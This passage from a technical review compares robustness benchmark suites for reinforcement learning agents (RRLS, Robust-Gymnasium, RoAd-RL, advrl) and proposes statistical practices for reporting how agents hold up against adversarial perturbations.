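| HalfCheetah | Torso mass | 6.36 | 0.1 to 7.0 |
| Hopper | Torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| Walker | Torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1 to 5.0 |

The ranges differ widely between robots. Ant's leg can have 75 times its normal mass, while HalfCheetah's torso can be at most 10 percent heavier than normal. Hopper's tested range excludes its normal torso mass.

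To evaluate an agent, RRLS lays a regular grid over the parameter ranges and creates one environment for each grid point. With ten values per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 environments. The agent runs several episodes in each, and the experimenter reports the lowest or the average return. Because no attacker needs training, RRLS is the closest of these suites to RobustBench. A grid is practical here because the attack consists of three numbers that stay constant for the episode, whereas an observation attacker in Hopper chooses eleven numbers at each of up to 1,000 steps. The lowest return on the grid can still overestimate the worst-case return, since an agent may do worse between grid points.

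Zouitine and colleagues trained five algorithms on five of the tasks, with ten random seeds each. They rescaled the returns so that undefended TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3, the method they treat as the state of the art, scores 1. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

| Algorithm | Training | Lowest return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | On the normal robot only | 0 | 0 |
| NR-MDP | With an adversary that alters the agent's actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |
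| RARL | With an adversary that pushes the robot | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Domain randomization | With new random parameters in each episode | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | With an adversary that chooses the parameters | 1 | 1 |

M2TD3 has the highest minimum return and domain randomization has the highest average, so the ranking depends on the choice of statistic even when the perturbation set is fixed. RARL has a higher minimum return than domain randomization on Ant and HumanoidStandup, and a lower one on the other three tasks. The paper's text mistakenly swaps these two groups of tasks.

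The rescaling makes scores hard to compare across papers. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3 scores 1.0 with a spread of 3.32, more than three times the gap between TD3 and M2TD3 that defines the scale. Another group that retrained both could get quite different scores for the same third agent. Zouitine and colleagues also publish the raw returns, which avoid this problem.

RRLS also lets an adversary act during the episode, for example by applying forces of up to 3 units in each direction to Hopper's foot. In one such test, RARL and NR-MDP each faced the adversary from their own training. On HalfCheetah, RARL's return was −74 and NR-MDP's was 10,990. Zouitine and colleagues warn that this doesn't make NR-MDP the better method, because the two adversaries had different powers. The table therefore includes results from incompatible threat models, even though both methods were tested in the same suite.

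The suite leaves out observation attacks, so it cannot settle any of the disagreements about SA-PPO, ATLA or RADIAL.

### Disturbance modes in Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers far more channels. Its "disruptors" sit between the agent and its environment and can alter the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment itself. The paper reports over sixty tasks in eleven groups, including MuJoCo robots, robot hands, kitchen tasks and teams of agents. The *Overview* in the project's documentation gives a count of at least 170 tasks.

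A user picks a task, one or more disruptors, a mode and a frequency. Gu and colleagues used the following settings in their own tests:

| Mode | What it changes | Examples of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbance | Any channel, through Gaussian or uniform noise | Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.15 or 0.3; uniform from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Adversarial disturbance | Any channel, with an algorithm choosing the change | Observation noise between 0.2 and 0.8 |
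| Internal dynamic shift | The robot's body or dynamics | Hopper's torso length from 0.3 to 0.5; gravity from 9.81 to 19.82 |
| External disturbance | The robot's surroundings | A door at another distance with its handle at another height |

Users can set the disruptor to act at every step, at fixed intervals, at random times or once per episode, and in training, testing or both. Gu and colleagues used intervals of 50, 100 and 500 steps. Their paper suggests perturbation magnitudes for several kinds of algorithm and ranks random noise as easy and adversarial attacks as hard, but it doesn't prescribe a budget.

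The suggested noise does not correspond to the budgets in the observation-attack papers. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it has no ε. With a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings, at least one reading moves by more than 0.15 in 91 percent of steps. If the units match, the noise exceeds the conventional budget of 0.15 in most steps. However, random noise usually does much less damage than a targeted attack of the same size. Uniform noise from 0.2 to 0.8 is equivalent to a constant offset of 0.5 plus uniform noise of up to 0.3 in either direction.

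The size of the Gaussian noise is also uncertain. Gu and colleagues call its second parameter a variance when defining the noise and a standard deviation when describing the experiments. A variance of 0.1 would mean a standard deviation of 0.32.

The label "post-training" is similarly ambiguous about when the disturbance occurs. In the main text, it means that the disturbance occurs only during testing. In an appendix experiment with the same label, the agent is trained with disturbed rewards and then tested without any disturbance, which measures how robust training is to false rewards.

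### What Robust-Gymnasium's tests found

PPO's return on HalfCheetah-v4 fell as the noise grew, and it fell faster if the agent had trained without noise. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did much worse on Ant-v5 when gravity and wind varied. PCRPO, one of the algorithms tested that must also respect safety limits, did better with disturbances than without them. Gu and colleagues suggest that some disturbance in training may help. They used three seeds for single agents and five for teams. They report learning curves but no table of final returns, so later researchers would have to read the scores off a graph.

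ATLA, tested as a defense, was less stable than the RSC method on two robot-arm tasks. The tests changed a door's position or an object's position and color, whereas ATLA trains agents to withstand false observations. Its training budget was also only 0.01. The result shows that ATLA does not help much with a kind of change it was not designed for, but has little bearing on the Hopper and Walker2d scores in other papers.

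The adversarial mode accepts any algorithm as the attacker, but Gu and colleagues demonstrate it only with a large language model (LLM). The program sends the LLM the agent's observation, the current and previous rewards and a permitted noise range, with a request for a slightly altered observation, then passes the reply to the agent. Against PPO on Ant-v4, this attack did more damage than uniform noise from the same range, and attacking every 100 steps did more damage than every 500.

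The LLM is a weak substitute for a worst-case attacker. It does not train against the agent, and its prompt contains no record of which earlier changes did harm. The published code example does not check that the LLM's reply stays within the range, so some of the advantage over uniform noise could come from larger changes. Repeating the test would also require the same version of the LLM. SA-RL and PA-AD would fit the interface, but a user would have to supply and tune them. Until someone does, an agent that passes the adversarial mode has not faced an attack comparable to those in the 2021 ATLA paper.

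### RoAd-RL's attacks and budgets

Mohan and colleagues built the RoAd-RL library for observation attacks. At each step, an attack alters the observation, an optional defense processes the result, and the policy chooses an action. The defenses work only at test time, for instance by averaging recent observations, and leave the trained policy unchanged. The library includes no defenses that change training, such as SA-PPO and RADIAL.

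The benchmark covers two tasks. LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, gives the agent eight readings, and Highway, a driving task, gives it 25. For each task, Mohan and colleagues trained one agent with DQN, one with PPO and one with SAC. They tested the six agents at ε = 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with three seeds and 40 episodes per seed. A formula derives each episode's seed from the experiment's seed, so another group can replay the same starting conditions.

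The paper reports 192 combinations of six agents, four attack settings (including no attack) and eight defense settings. The results table has only seven defense settings, which would make 168 combinations. The missing setting is probably a defense that clips observations to a fixed range, since it is in the library but not in the list of tested defenses.

The three attacks use gradients and need no training. FGSM takes one step and PGD takes ten. JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack) changes only the two most influential readings at each iteration. The norm is ℓ∞ for agents with discrete actions and ℓ2 for agents with continuous actions, so at the same ε, SAC faces a smaller perturbation set than DQN. On LunarLander, the ℓ2 ball fills 1.6 percent of the ℓ∞ cube's volume. On Highway, an attacker with ε = 0.05 can move all 25 readings at once by 0.05 each against DQN, but by only 0.01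 each against SAC. The published FGSM formula moves every reading by ε, which would break the ℓ2 limit, so the code must either use another formula for SAC or exceed the stated budget.

Each score below is the combined return at all five budgets divided by the score without attack or defense, so 1 means no loss.

| Agent | Attack | No defense | Temporal smoothing | Outlier clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
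| LunarLander, DQN | FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | −0.453 |
| | PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | −0.467 |
| LunarLander, SAC | FGSM | 0.967 | 0.970 | −0.862 |
| | PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.846 |
| Highway, DQN | PGD | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.988 |
| Highway, PPO | PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.302 |

Mohan and colleagues' results show that a defense can do more harm than the attack. Outlier clipping, which pulls unusual readings back toward recent ones, turns a modest loss on LunarLander into a complete failure. On Highway, temporal smoothing, which averages the last three observations, nearly halves the score of a SAC agent that the attacks had not harmed. This result, from their own table, contradicts their claim that smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance".

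The benefit of smoothing on LunarLander may also be smaller than it looks. The attack receives the observation and the policy but not the defense, so averaging dilutes the perturbation it optimizes. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could repeat one perturbation for three steps, and the average would preserve it in full.

PGD's default settings could explain why it did less damage to DQN than FGSM, a result Mohan and colleagues attribute to the sensitivity of the agent's decisions. PGD takes ten steps of size ε/10, so unless it starts from a random point, a reading reaches the edge of the permitted range only if all ten steps go in the same direction, whereas FGSM moves it there in one step.

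The PPO agent on Highway scores 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defense, including those that severely degrade the SAC agent's performance. An agent that always takes the same action, like the fixed policy in the three-state example at the start, would get the same scores. The PPO agent on LunarLander scores up to 1.471 under attack because it had learned the task poorly and some perturbations happened to help. Mohan and colleagues say that this is not real robustness, but sorting the table by score would rank the agent first.

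RoAd-RL standardizes the order of operations, the seeds and the file formats better than it does the threat model. Users set their own list of budgets, and even the paper's code example leaves out 0.005. The library has no learned attackers, so it cannot be used to check the claims made for defenses that fail mainly against RS, SA-RL or PA-AD.

### Saved agents and attackers in advrl

Andam and colleagues addressed that problem with advrl, a library released with the Advis paper in September 2026. It contains undefended PPO, the paper's six defenses and six types of attack: random noise, the critic attack, MAD, RS, SA-RL and PA-AD. Each method has its own file, so a researcher can change one defense without editing the others.

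The saved files supply much of the information that published tables lack:

| What advrl saves | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Running mean, variance and count of each reading | Freeze the normalization and convert ε into physical units |
| List of environment wrappers | Check for clipping, frame skipping and similar changes |
| Network weights, full configuration and launch command | Attack the same agent again, or retrain it |
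| Settings of the attack and the attacked agent | See which ε and attacker configuration produced a score |
| Test seeds and the reward of every episode | Repeat the test, or replace one summary statistic with another |

With the episode rewards, anyone could calculate both the plain mean and the average over the middle half of the episodes for cases such as SA-PPO's 2026 score on Walker2d. The configuration also helps identify the unit of ε, which is missing from the Advis paper. Attacks in advrl alter the policy network's inputs, and the sample configuration normalizes observations before they reach the network, which supports reading ε in standard deviations. Readers can do these checks only if the authors publish the files with the paper.

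The advrl library also adds variation by offering power iteration, besides SGLD and convex relaxation, for the search inside SA-PPO's penalty. Power iteration evaluates the gradient at a small random distance from the true state, then jumps to the corner of the cube indicated by the gradient's signs. Andam and colleagues compared the three methods during training. Convex relaxation gave far larger values than ten steps of SGLD, and they judge that power iteration gave a better estimate than SGLD with a single step. The true maximum lies between the value at the corner that power iteration finds and the upper bound from convex relaxation. The strength of the penalty at the same κ therefore depends on the method, so "SA-PPO trained with advrl" does not fully describe an agent without its configuration file.

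The user still chooses the budget. Andam and colleagues used the conventional values in their main comparison, and tried other budgets only with the RS attack. Computing time is the main obstacle to making their full attack search a standard. Even a group with 100 processors would need roughly 14 hours to score one agent on one task, compared with minutes for a gradient attack. The published experiments also cover only MuJoCo tasks and the ℓ∞ norm, mostly with PPO.

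### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers do not yet seem to have settled on any of these suites. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers work from 2025, calls RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium promising but young, and less widely adopted than general robustness libraries. RoAd-RL and advrl appeared in June and September 2026, so it is too early to judge their adoption.

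The parameter ranges in RRLS are the closest thing to a shared protocol, and they are older than the suite. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), published four months after RRLS, uses the same ranges for Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper but credits the protocol to Tanabe and colleagues, whose 2022 paper introduced M2TD3. In the 2025 and 2026 studies of observation attacks discussed earlier, the budgets either came from the 2020 and 2021 papers or were new.

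The developers have not built much on each other's work either. Gu and colleagues discuss RRLS and present their suite as a broader successor. Mohan and colleagues cite neither suite, and Andam and colleagues cite none of the other three. Both 2026 papers describe their software as "unified".

RRLS, Robust-Gymnasium and advrl all produce a robustness score for HalfCheetah, but they test different things, and none of the scores can be converted into another. RRLS tests whether an agent can run with a different torso mass or on a different floor. Robust-Gymnasium's main example tests whether the agent can cope with Gaussian noise, and advrl tests the agent against trained attackers inside an ℓ∞ cube.

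So far, the suites have therefore increased the variety of protocols more than they have reduced it. They make it easier to repeat a test within one suite, and advrl could make observation-attack papers easier to compare if other groups publish agents in its format. But none of the four papers prescribes a budget for observation attacks or describes a leaderboard for submitted agents. Someone would have to train new attackers against every submission to such a leaderboard, whereas RobustBench runs the same attack on every classifier.

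| Suite | Channel | Norm | Budget rule | Attackers | Environment version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRLS | Physical parameters, forces, actions | None; a range for each parameter or force | Default ranges | Grid of constant changes; adversaries trained with the agent | MuJoCo; Ant has 27 readings, as in v4 |
| Robust-Gymnasium | Observations, rewards, actions, environment | None; a noise distribution or range | User's choice, with suggested values | Random noise and an LLM; users can add others | MuJoCo v2 to v5; published tests use v4 and v5 |
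| RoAd-RL | Observations | ℓ∞ for discrete actions, ℓ2 for continuous | User's choice; five values from 0 to 0.05 in the benchmark | FGSM, PGD, JSMA | LunarLander-v2, highway-v0 |
| advrl | Observations | ℓ∞ | User's choice; conventional values in the main comparison | Random noise, critic, MAD, RS, SA-RL, PA-AD | MuJoCo v5 |

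## Proposals for reporting robustness results

Users of the software suites must decide for themselves how to turn thousands of test episodes into a published score. Proposals for how to do this come from robustness research and from general work on reinforcement learning and image classification. The main choices are the range of perturbation budgets to test, the summary statistic, the number of training runs and the settings to report with the result.

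### Return curves and the area under them

A return curve plots an agent's return under attack against ε, starting with the nominal return at ε = 0. The worst-case return cannot rise with ε, so a clear rise in a measured curve means that the attackers at the larger budget were too weak. Researchers can guard against this by also testing each budget with the attackers found at smaller budgets, whose perturbations are still permitted.

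Mohan and colleagues reduce the curve to one number in RoAd-RL, the normalized area under it. The usual way to estimate such an area is the trapezoid rule, which joins neighboring points by straight lines. If Rᵢ is the return at budget εᵢ, the area is

Σ (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ)(Rᵢ + Rᵢ₊₁)/2.

In the text of their paper, they divide this area by the "clean unattacked baseline", but in the caption of the results table they divide it by the area for the clean run. Only the caption fits the published scores. Over their range of 0 to 0.05, an agent that loses no return has an area of 0.05 times its nominal return, so dividing by the return alone would give it a score of 0.05 instead of 1.

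An invented example shows how much the range and the divisor matter:

| Agent | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | Area up to 0.1 | Area up to 0.2 | Area up to 0.1, divided by nominal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.135 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.075 | 0.1425 | 0.094 |

Agent A leads if the curve stops at 0.1, but B leads if it continues to 0.2. Dividing by each agent's own nominal return puts B ahead even at 0.1, because B's nominal return is lower. Researchers who choose the range or the divisor after seeing the results can therefore determine which agent ranks first.

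The range of ε also changes the ranking in real scores. Andam and colleagues ran RS attacks on Walker2d at ε = 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. SA-PPO's returns were 803, 410 and 107, and RADIAL's were 543, 542 and 476. Between 0.05 and 0.075, SA-PPO has the larger area under the return curve, 15.2 to 13.6. Extending the range to 0.1 puts RADIAL ahead, 26.3 to 21.6. The curves also depend on the attacks used. When SA-RL and PA-AD are included, RADIAL already leads at 0.05.

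Dividing by an agent's own nominal return is especially risky when that return is close to zero. RoAd-RL reports a normalized area of −16.7 for a poorly trained PPO agent on LunarLander under one combination of attack and defense. A nominal return of 15 and an average return of −250 would give about this score. Dividing all agents' areas by the same number, such as the nominal return of one undefended agent, would preserve the order of the raw areas.

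The spacing of the tested budgets also affects how much weight each return gets. With RoAd-RL's five values of ε, the trapezoid rule gives 40 percent of the weight to the return at ε = 0.025 and only 5 percent to the nominal return.

Another option is to report the ε at which an agent has lost a fixed share of its return. On HalfCheetah, Chen and colleagues measured discounted returns under four attacks at budgets up to 0.20. If we interpolate linearly between the lowest returns at each budget, undefended PPO loses a fifth of its return at about 0.05 and ATLA at about 0.08, while SA-PPO and WocaR-RL still keep more than four fifths at 0.20. This ε is easier to interpret than an area, but it still measures each agent against its own nominal return, and authors have to fix the share in advance.

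### Mean, median, minimum and CVaR over attackers

At a single ε, a large attacker search produces hundreds of returns per agent. Sort them from lowest to highest as J₁, J₂, …, Jₙ. The minimum is J₁. With k = αn, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is

CVaR_α = (J₁ + … + Jₖ)/k.

A small α comes close to the minimum, and α = 1 gives the mean.

In the five-agent test by Andam and colleagues, Agent 1 ranks above Agent 5 by both mean and median, even though Agent 1 has catastrophic failures and no attack configuration brought Agent 5 close to zero. A real attacker would pick a configuration that defeats Agent 1.

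The mean also has the weakness of depending on how many weak attackers the researchers include. Suppose 5 of 100 attackers reduce an agent's return to 200 and the other 95 leave it at 3,000. The mean is 2,860, and CVaR at 5 percent is 200. If the researchers add 100 more attackers that leave the return at 3,000, the mean rises to 2,930. CVaR at 5 percent rises to 1,600, because the worst 5 percent now includes five harmless attackers. The minimum stays at 200. Papers should therefore report the attacker search space with any CVaR score, and a fair comparison of two agents requires the same search space for both.

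The level of α can also change the ranking. In their A3C experiments on Hopper, Andam and colleagues obtained these returns under RS attacks:

| Defense | Minimum | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO penalty | 992 | 995 | 999 |
| RADIAL | 955 | 980 | 1,016 |
| Advis | 996 | 1,008 | 1,022 |

The SA-PPO penalty beats RADIAL on the first two measures and loses on the third, though the gaps are small. The reversal matters more for the PPO agents on Walker2d. Advis's minimum is 1,754 points higher than SA-PPO's, but SA-PPO has the higher CVaR at levels above about 0.02. That level covers about 47 of the 2,328 attackers, so SA-PPO's very low minimum comes from a small group of unusually effective attackers.

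Andam and colleagues recommend choosing α according to how serious rare failures would be. This makes sense if α describes how likely an opponent is to find a strong attack. But the share of strong attackers in a grid is not the probability of meeting one in practice, because an opponent with enough computing time can run the whole search and keep the best result. The minimum is the relevant number for a worst-case claim, and CVaR adds information about how hard the search was.

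### Attackers, episodes and training runs

A robustness score varies with the attacker, the episodes, and the training run. Because an opponent chooses the attacker, the appropriate summary across attackers is the lowest score. An average with an interval is appropriate for episodes and training runs, which are random samples.

The result depends on whether you average over agents before or after taking the minimum over attackers. Suppose attacker X reduces one trained agent's score to 500 and leaves a second agent's at 2,000, while attacker Y does the reverse. Averaging over the agents first gives 1,250 for both attackers, so the reported minimum is 1,250. Taking the minimum for each agent first gives 500 for both agents, so the reported average is 500. The second order fits an opponent who can adapt to the particular agent in use, but it requires a separate attacker search for every training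 run.

The word "seed" often leaves it unclear which kind of variation a paper measured. RoAd-RL's three seeds change the test episodes of one trained agent, so they don't measure how results vary when the agent is retrained. Andam and colleagues use three seeds to train each method and another 20 seeds, with 50 episodes each, to test every attack. The label CVaR is similarly ambiguous, since it can refer to the worst attackers or to the worst episodes under a single attacker.

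The minimum of many noisy averages can be far too low. If 2,328 attackers were equally strong and the average return under each had a standard error of 60 points, the lowest average would be about 200 points below the true value. Testing the strongest attacker again on fresh episodes removes this bias. Selecting agents by their scores against the full attack suite, as Andam and colleagues did, biases those scores upward. Attackers trained with new seeds after the selection would give a fairer score.

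### Interquartile means and confidence intervals

General reinforcement learning research had a similar problem with scores measured without attacks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained agents ten times with identical settings and divided the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

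Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers would need closer to 50 or 100 runs to draw reliable conclusions from median scores. They also found that changing the test procedure could affect scores more than the choice of algorithm. CURL had appeared better than DER, an older method, but when they evaluated DER with CURL's procedure, DER scored far above CURL's published result.

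They recommend the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, so that a few exceptional games or runs don't dominate the result. Each score is the average of 100 episodes from one training run on one game. Andam and colleagues cite this recommendation but apply the interquartile mean to the returns of single episodes, where it can hide failures. In a robustness test, the plain mean is the safer default over episodes, and the interquartile mean works better across tasks and runs.

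Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty with stratified bootstrap intervals. The procedure randomly draws training runs with replacement within each task, recalculates the summary, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the results. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap by default, but notes that it generally needs more data than Student's t intervals, which rest on stronger assumptions.

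Neither method solves the problem of having only three runs. On a single task, a bootstrap draws the lowest run three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7 percent. That is more than the 2.5 percent that a 95 percent interval cuts off at the bottom, so the interval extends from the lowest run to the highest. If scores vary symmetrically around the true mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the mean only 75 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also observed that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow.

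If the standard deviation between agents is 300 points, a 95 percent Student's t interval extends 745 points either side of the mean with three runs, 215 with ten and 137 with 21. Two defenses with three runs each would need to differ by about 680 points before a 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero, which is more than Advis's 441-point lead over SA-PPO on Hopper.

Large comparisons can produce false positives. Six methods on three tasks give 45 pairwise comparisons, and at the 5 percent level about two would appear significant even if all the methods were equally good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the field, suggests widening the intervals with a Bonferroni correction, which here means testing each comparison at the 0.11 percent level. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to report the size of each difference with its interval instead of using significance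 tests.

### Discounted and undiscounted returns

Discounting can make a severe attack look mild, but not equally so for every agent. The Hopper results of Chen and colleagues under PA-AD, with the perturbation boxes for a tolerance of 40 points, include both kinds of return:

| Agent | Discounted return | Loss | Episode return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 269.2 → 248.2 | 8% | 3,472 → 2,490 | 28% |
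| SA-PPO | 256.4 → 226.7 | 12% | 3,203 → 1,198 | 63% |
| ATLA | 257.5 → 129.8 | 50% | 3,228 → 924 | 71% |
| WocaR-RL | 267.9 → 246.2 | 8% | 3,358 → 1,663 | 50% |

PPO and WocaR-RL lose the same share of their discounted return, but WocaR-RL loses almost twice as large a share of its episode return as PPO does. Reporting both returns, along with the average episode length, would show whether an attack makes the robot fall early, fall late or just walk slowly.

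### A minimum report

Research on image classifiers offers general guidance on threat models. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues ask researchers to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and to design attacks for the particular defense under test. In reinforcement learning, Andam and colleagues follow the second recommendation by running separate attacker searches. They also criticize earlier papers for often omitting the attacker search space. The files that advrl saves cover several other items.

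The short report below combines these proposals and is filled in for Advis on Hopper. Items marked "Inferred" are not explicitly part of any proposal cited here, but follow from the problems described in earlier sections.

| Item | Advis on Hopper | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal, access and channel | Lower the return by altering observations; RS and PA-AD use the policy's weights | Carlini and colleagues |
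| Norm and size of the budget | ℓ∞, ε = 0.075 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Unit | Not stated; probably standard deviations | Inferred |
| Attack frequency | Every step | Inferred |
| Environment and wrappers | Hopper-v5; advrl saves the wrapper list | Andam and colleagues |
| Normalization statistics | Saved by advrl, not printed in the paper | Andam and colleagues |
| Tuning of the defense | 135 settings, with the final choice based on the full attack suite | Inferred |
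| Attacker search | 144 RS, 200 SA-RL and 432 PA-AD configurations, three seeds each, trained against this agent | Andam and colleagues |
| Nominal return | 2,600 | Mohan and colleagues |
| Lowest return for each attack | RS 1,613; SA-RL 1,569; PA-AD 1,642 | Andam and colleagues |
| CVaR over attackers | Plotted for α from 0.01 to 0.1, without a table of values | Andam and colleagues |
| Returns at other budgets | RS only: 2,006 at ε = 0.05 and 1,116 at ε = 0.1 | Mohan and colleagues |
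| Test episodes | 1,000 per attack; interquartile mean, standard deviation 267 for the strongest attack | Andam and colleagues |
| Plain mean and episode length | Not given | Inferred |
| Interval over training runs | Not given | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Strongest attacker retested on fresh episodes | Not given | Inferred |

The Advis paper already reports most of the items that require heavy computing. Several of the missing items, such as the unit and the plain mean, would require almost no computing, because advrl saves the necessary files. An interval over training runs is the exception and would require much more, because each run needs its own attackers.

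### The cost of large attacker searches

A standard that requires thousands of attackers would exclude many small research groups. A full search took Andam and colleagues 1,382 processor-hours per agent and task, so repeating it for ten training runs on one task would take 13,820 processor-hours. Requiring more attackers therefore leaves less compute for additional training runs.

As a compromise, researchers could run the full search on one agent and reuse only the strongest configurations on the others. At the average processor time per attacker in that search, training five attackers of each type takes about 8 processor-hours for each agent. Nine more agents would add 71 processor-hours, or 5 percent of the processor time for the original search. However, the best configurations may differ between training runs, as they do between defenses. Researchers could check this by running a second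 full search on one of the remaining agents.

Groups with different resources could also compare their results at the same number of attacker configurations. A full list of returns lets anyone calculate the lowest return that a smaller random search would find on average. Suppose 9 of 432 configurations reduce an agent's return to 500 and the rest leave it at 2,000. A random sample of 30 configurations includes at least one of the nine about 48 percent of the time, so the expected minimum is about 1,280. A small group that tried 30 configurations on its own agent should compare its lowest return with 1,280 rather than 500.

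Sharing files would further reduce the computation needed. Once a group has published an agent and the attackers trained against it, others can rerun those attackers by running only the test episodes, and use their computing time to train new ones. A small group can also disprove a robustness claim with a single successful attack. The large search is necessary mainly for authors who claim that their defense withstands attacks that defeat other defenses, and it is reasonable to expect more evidence from them.
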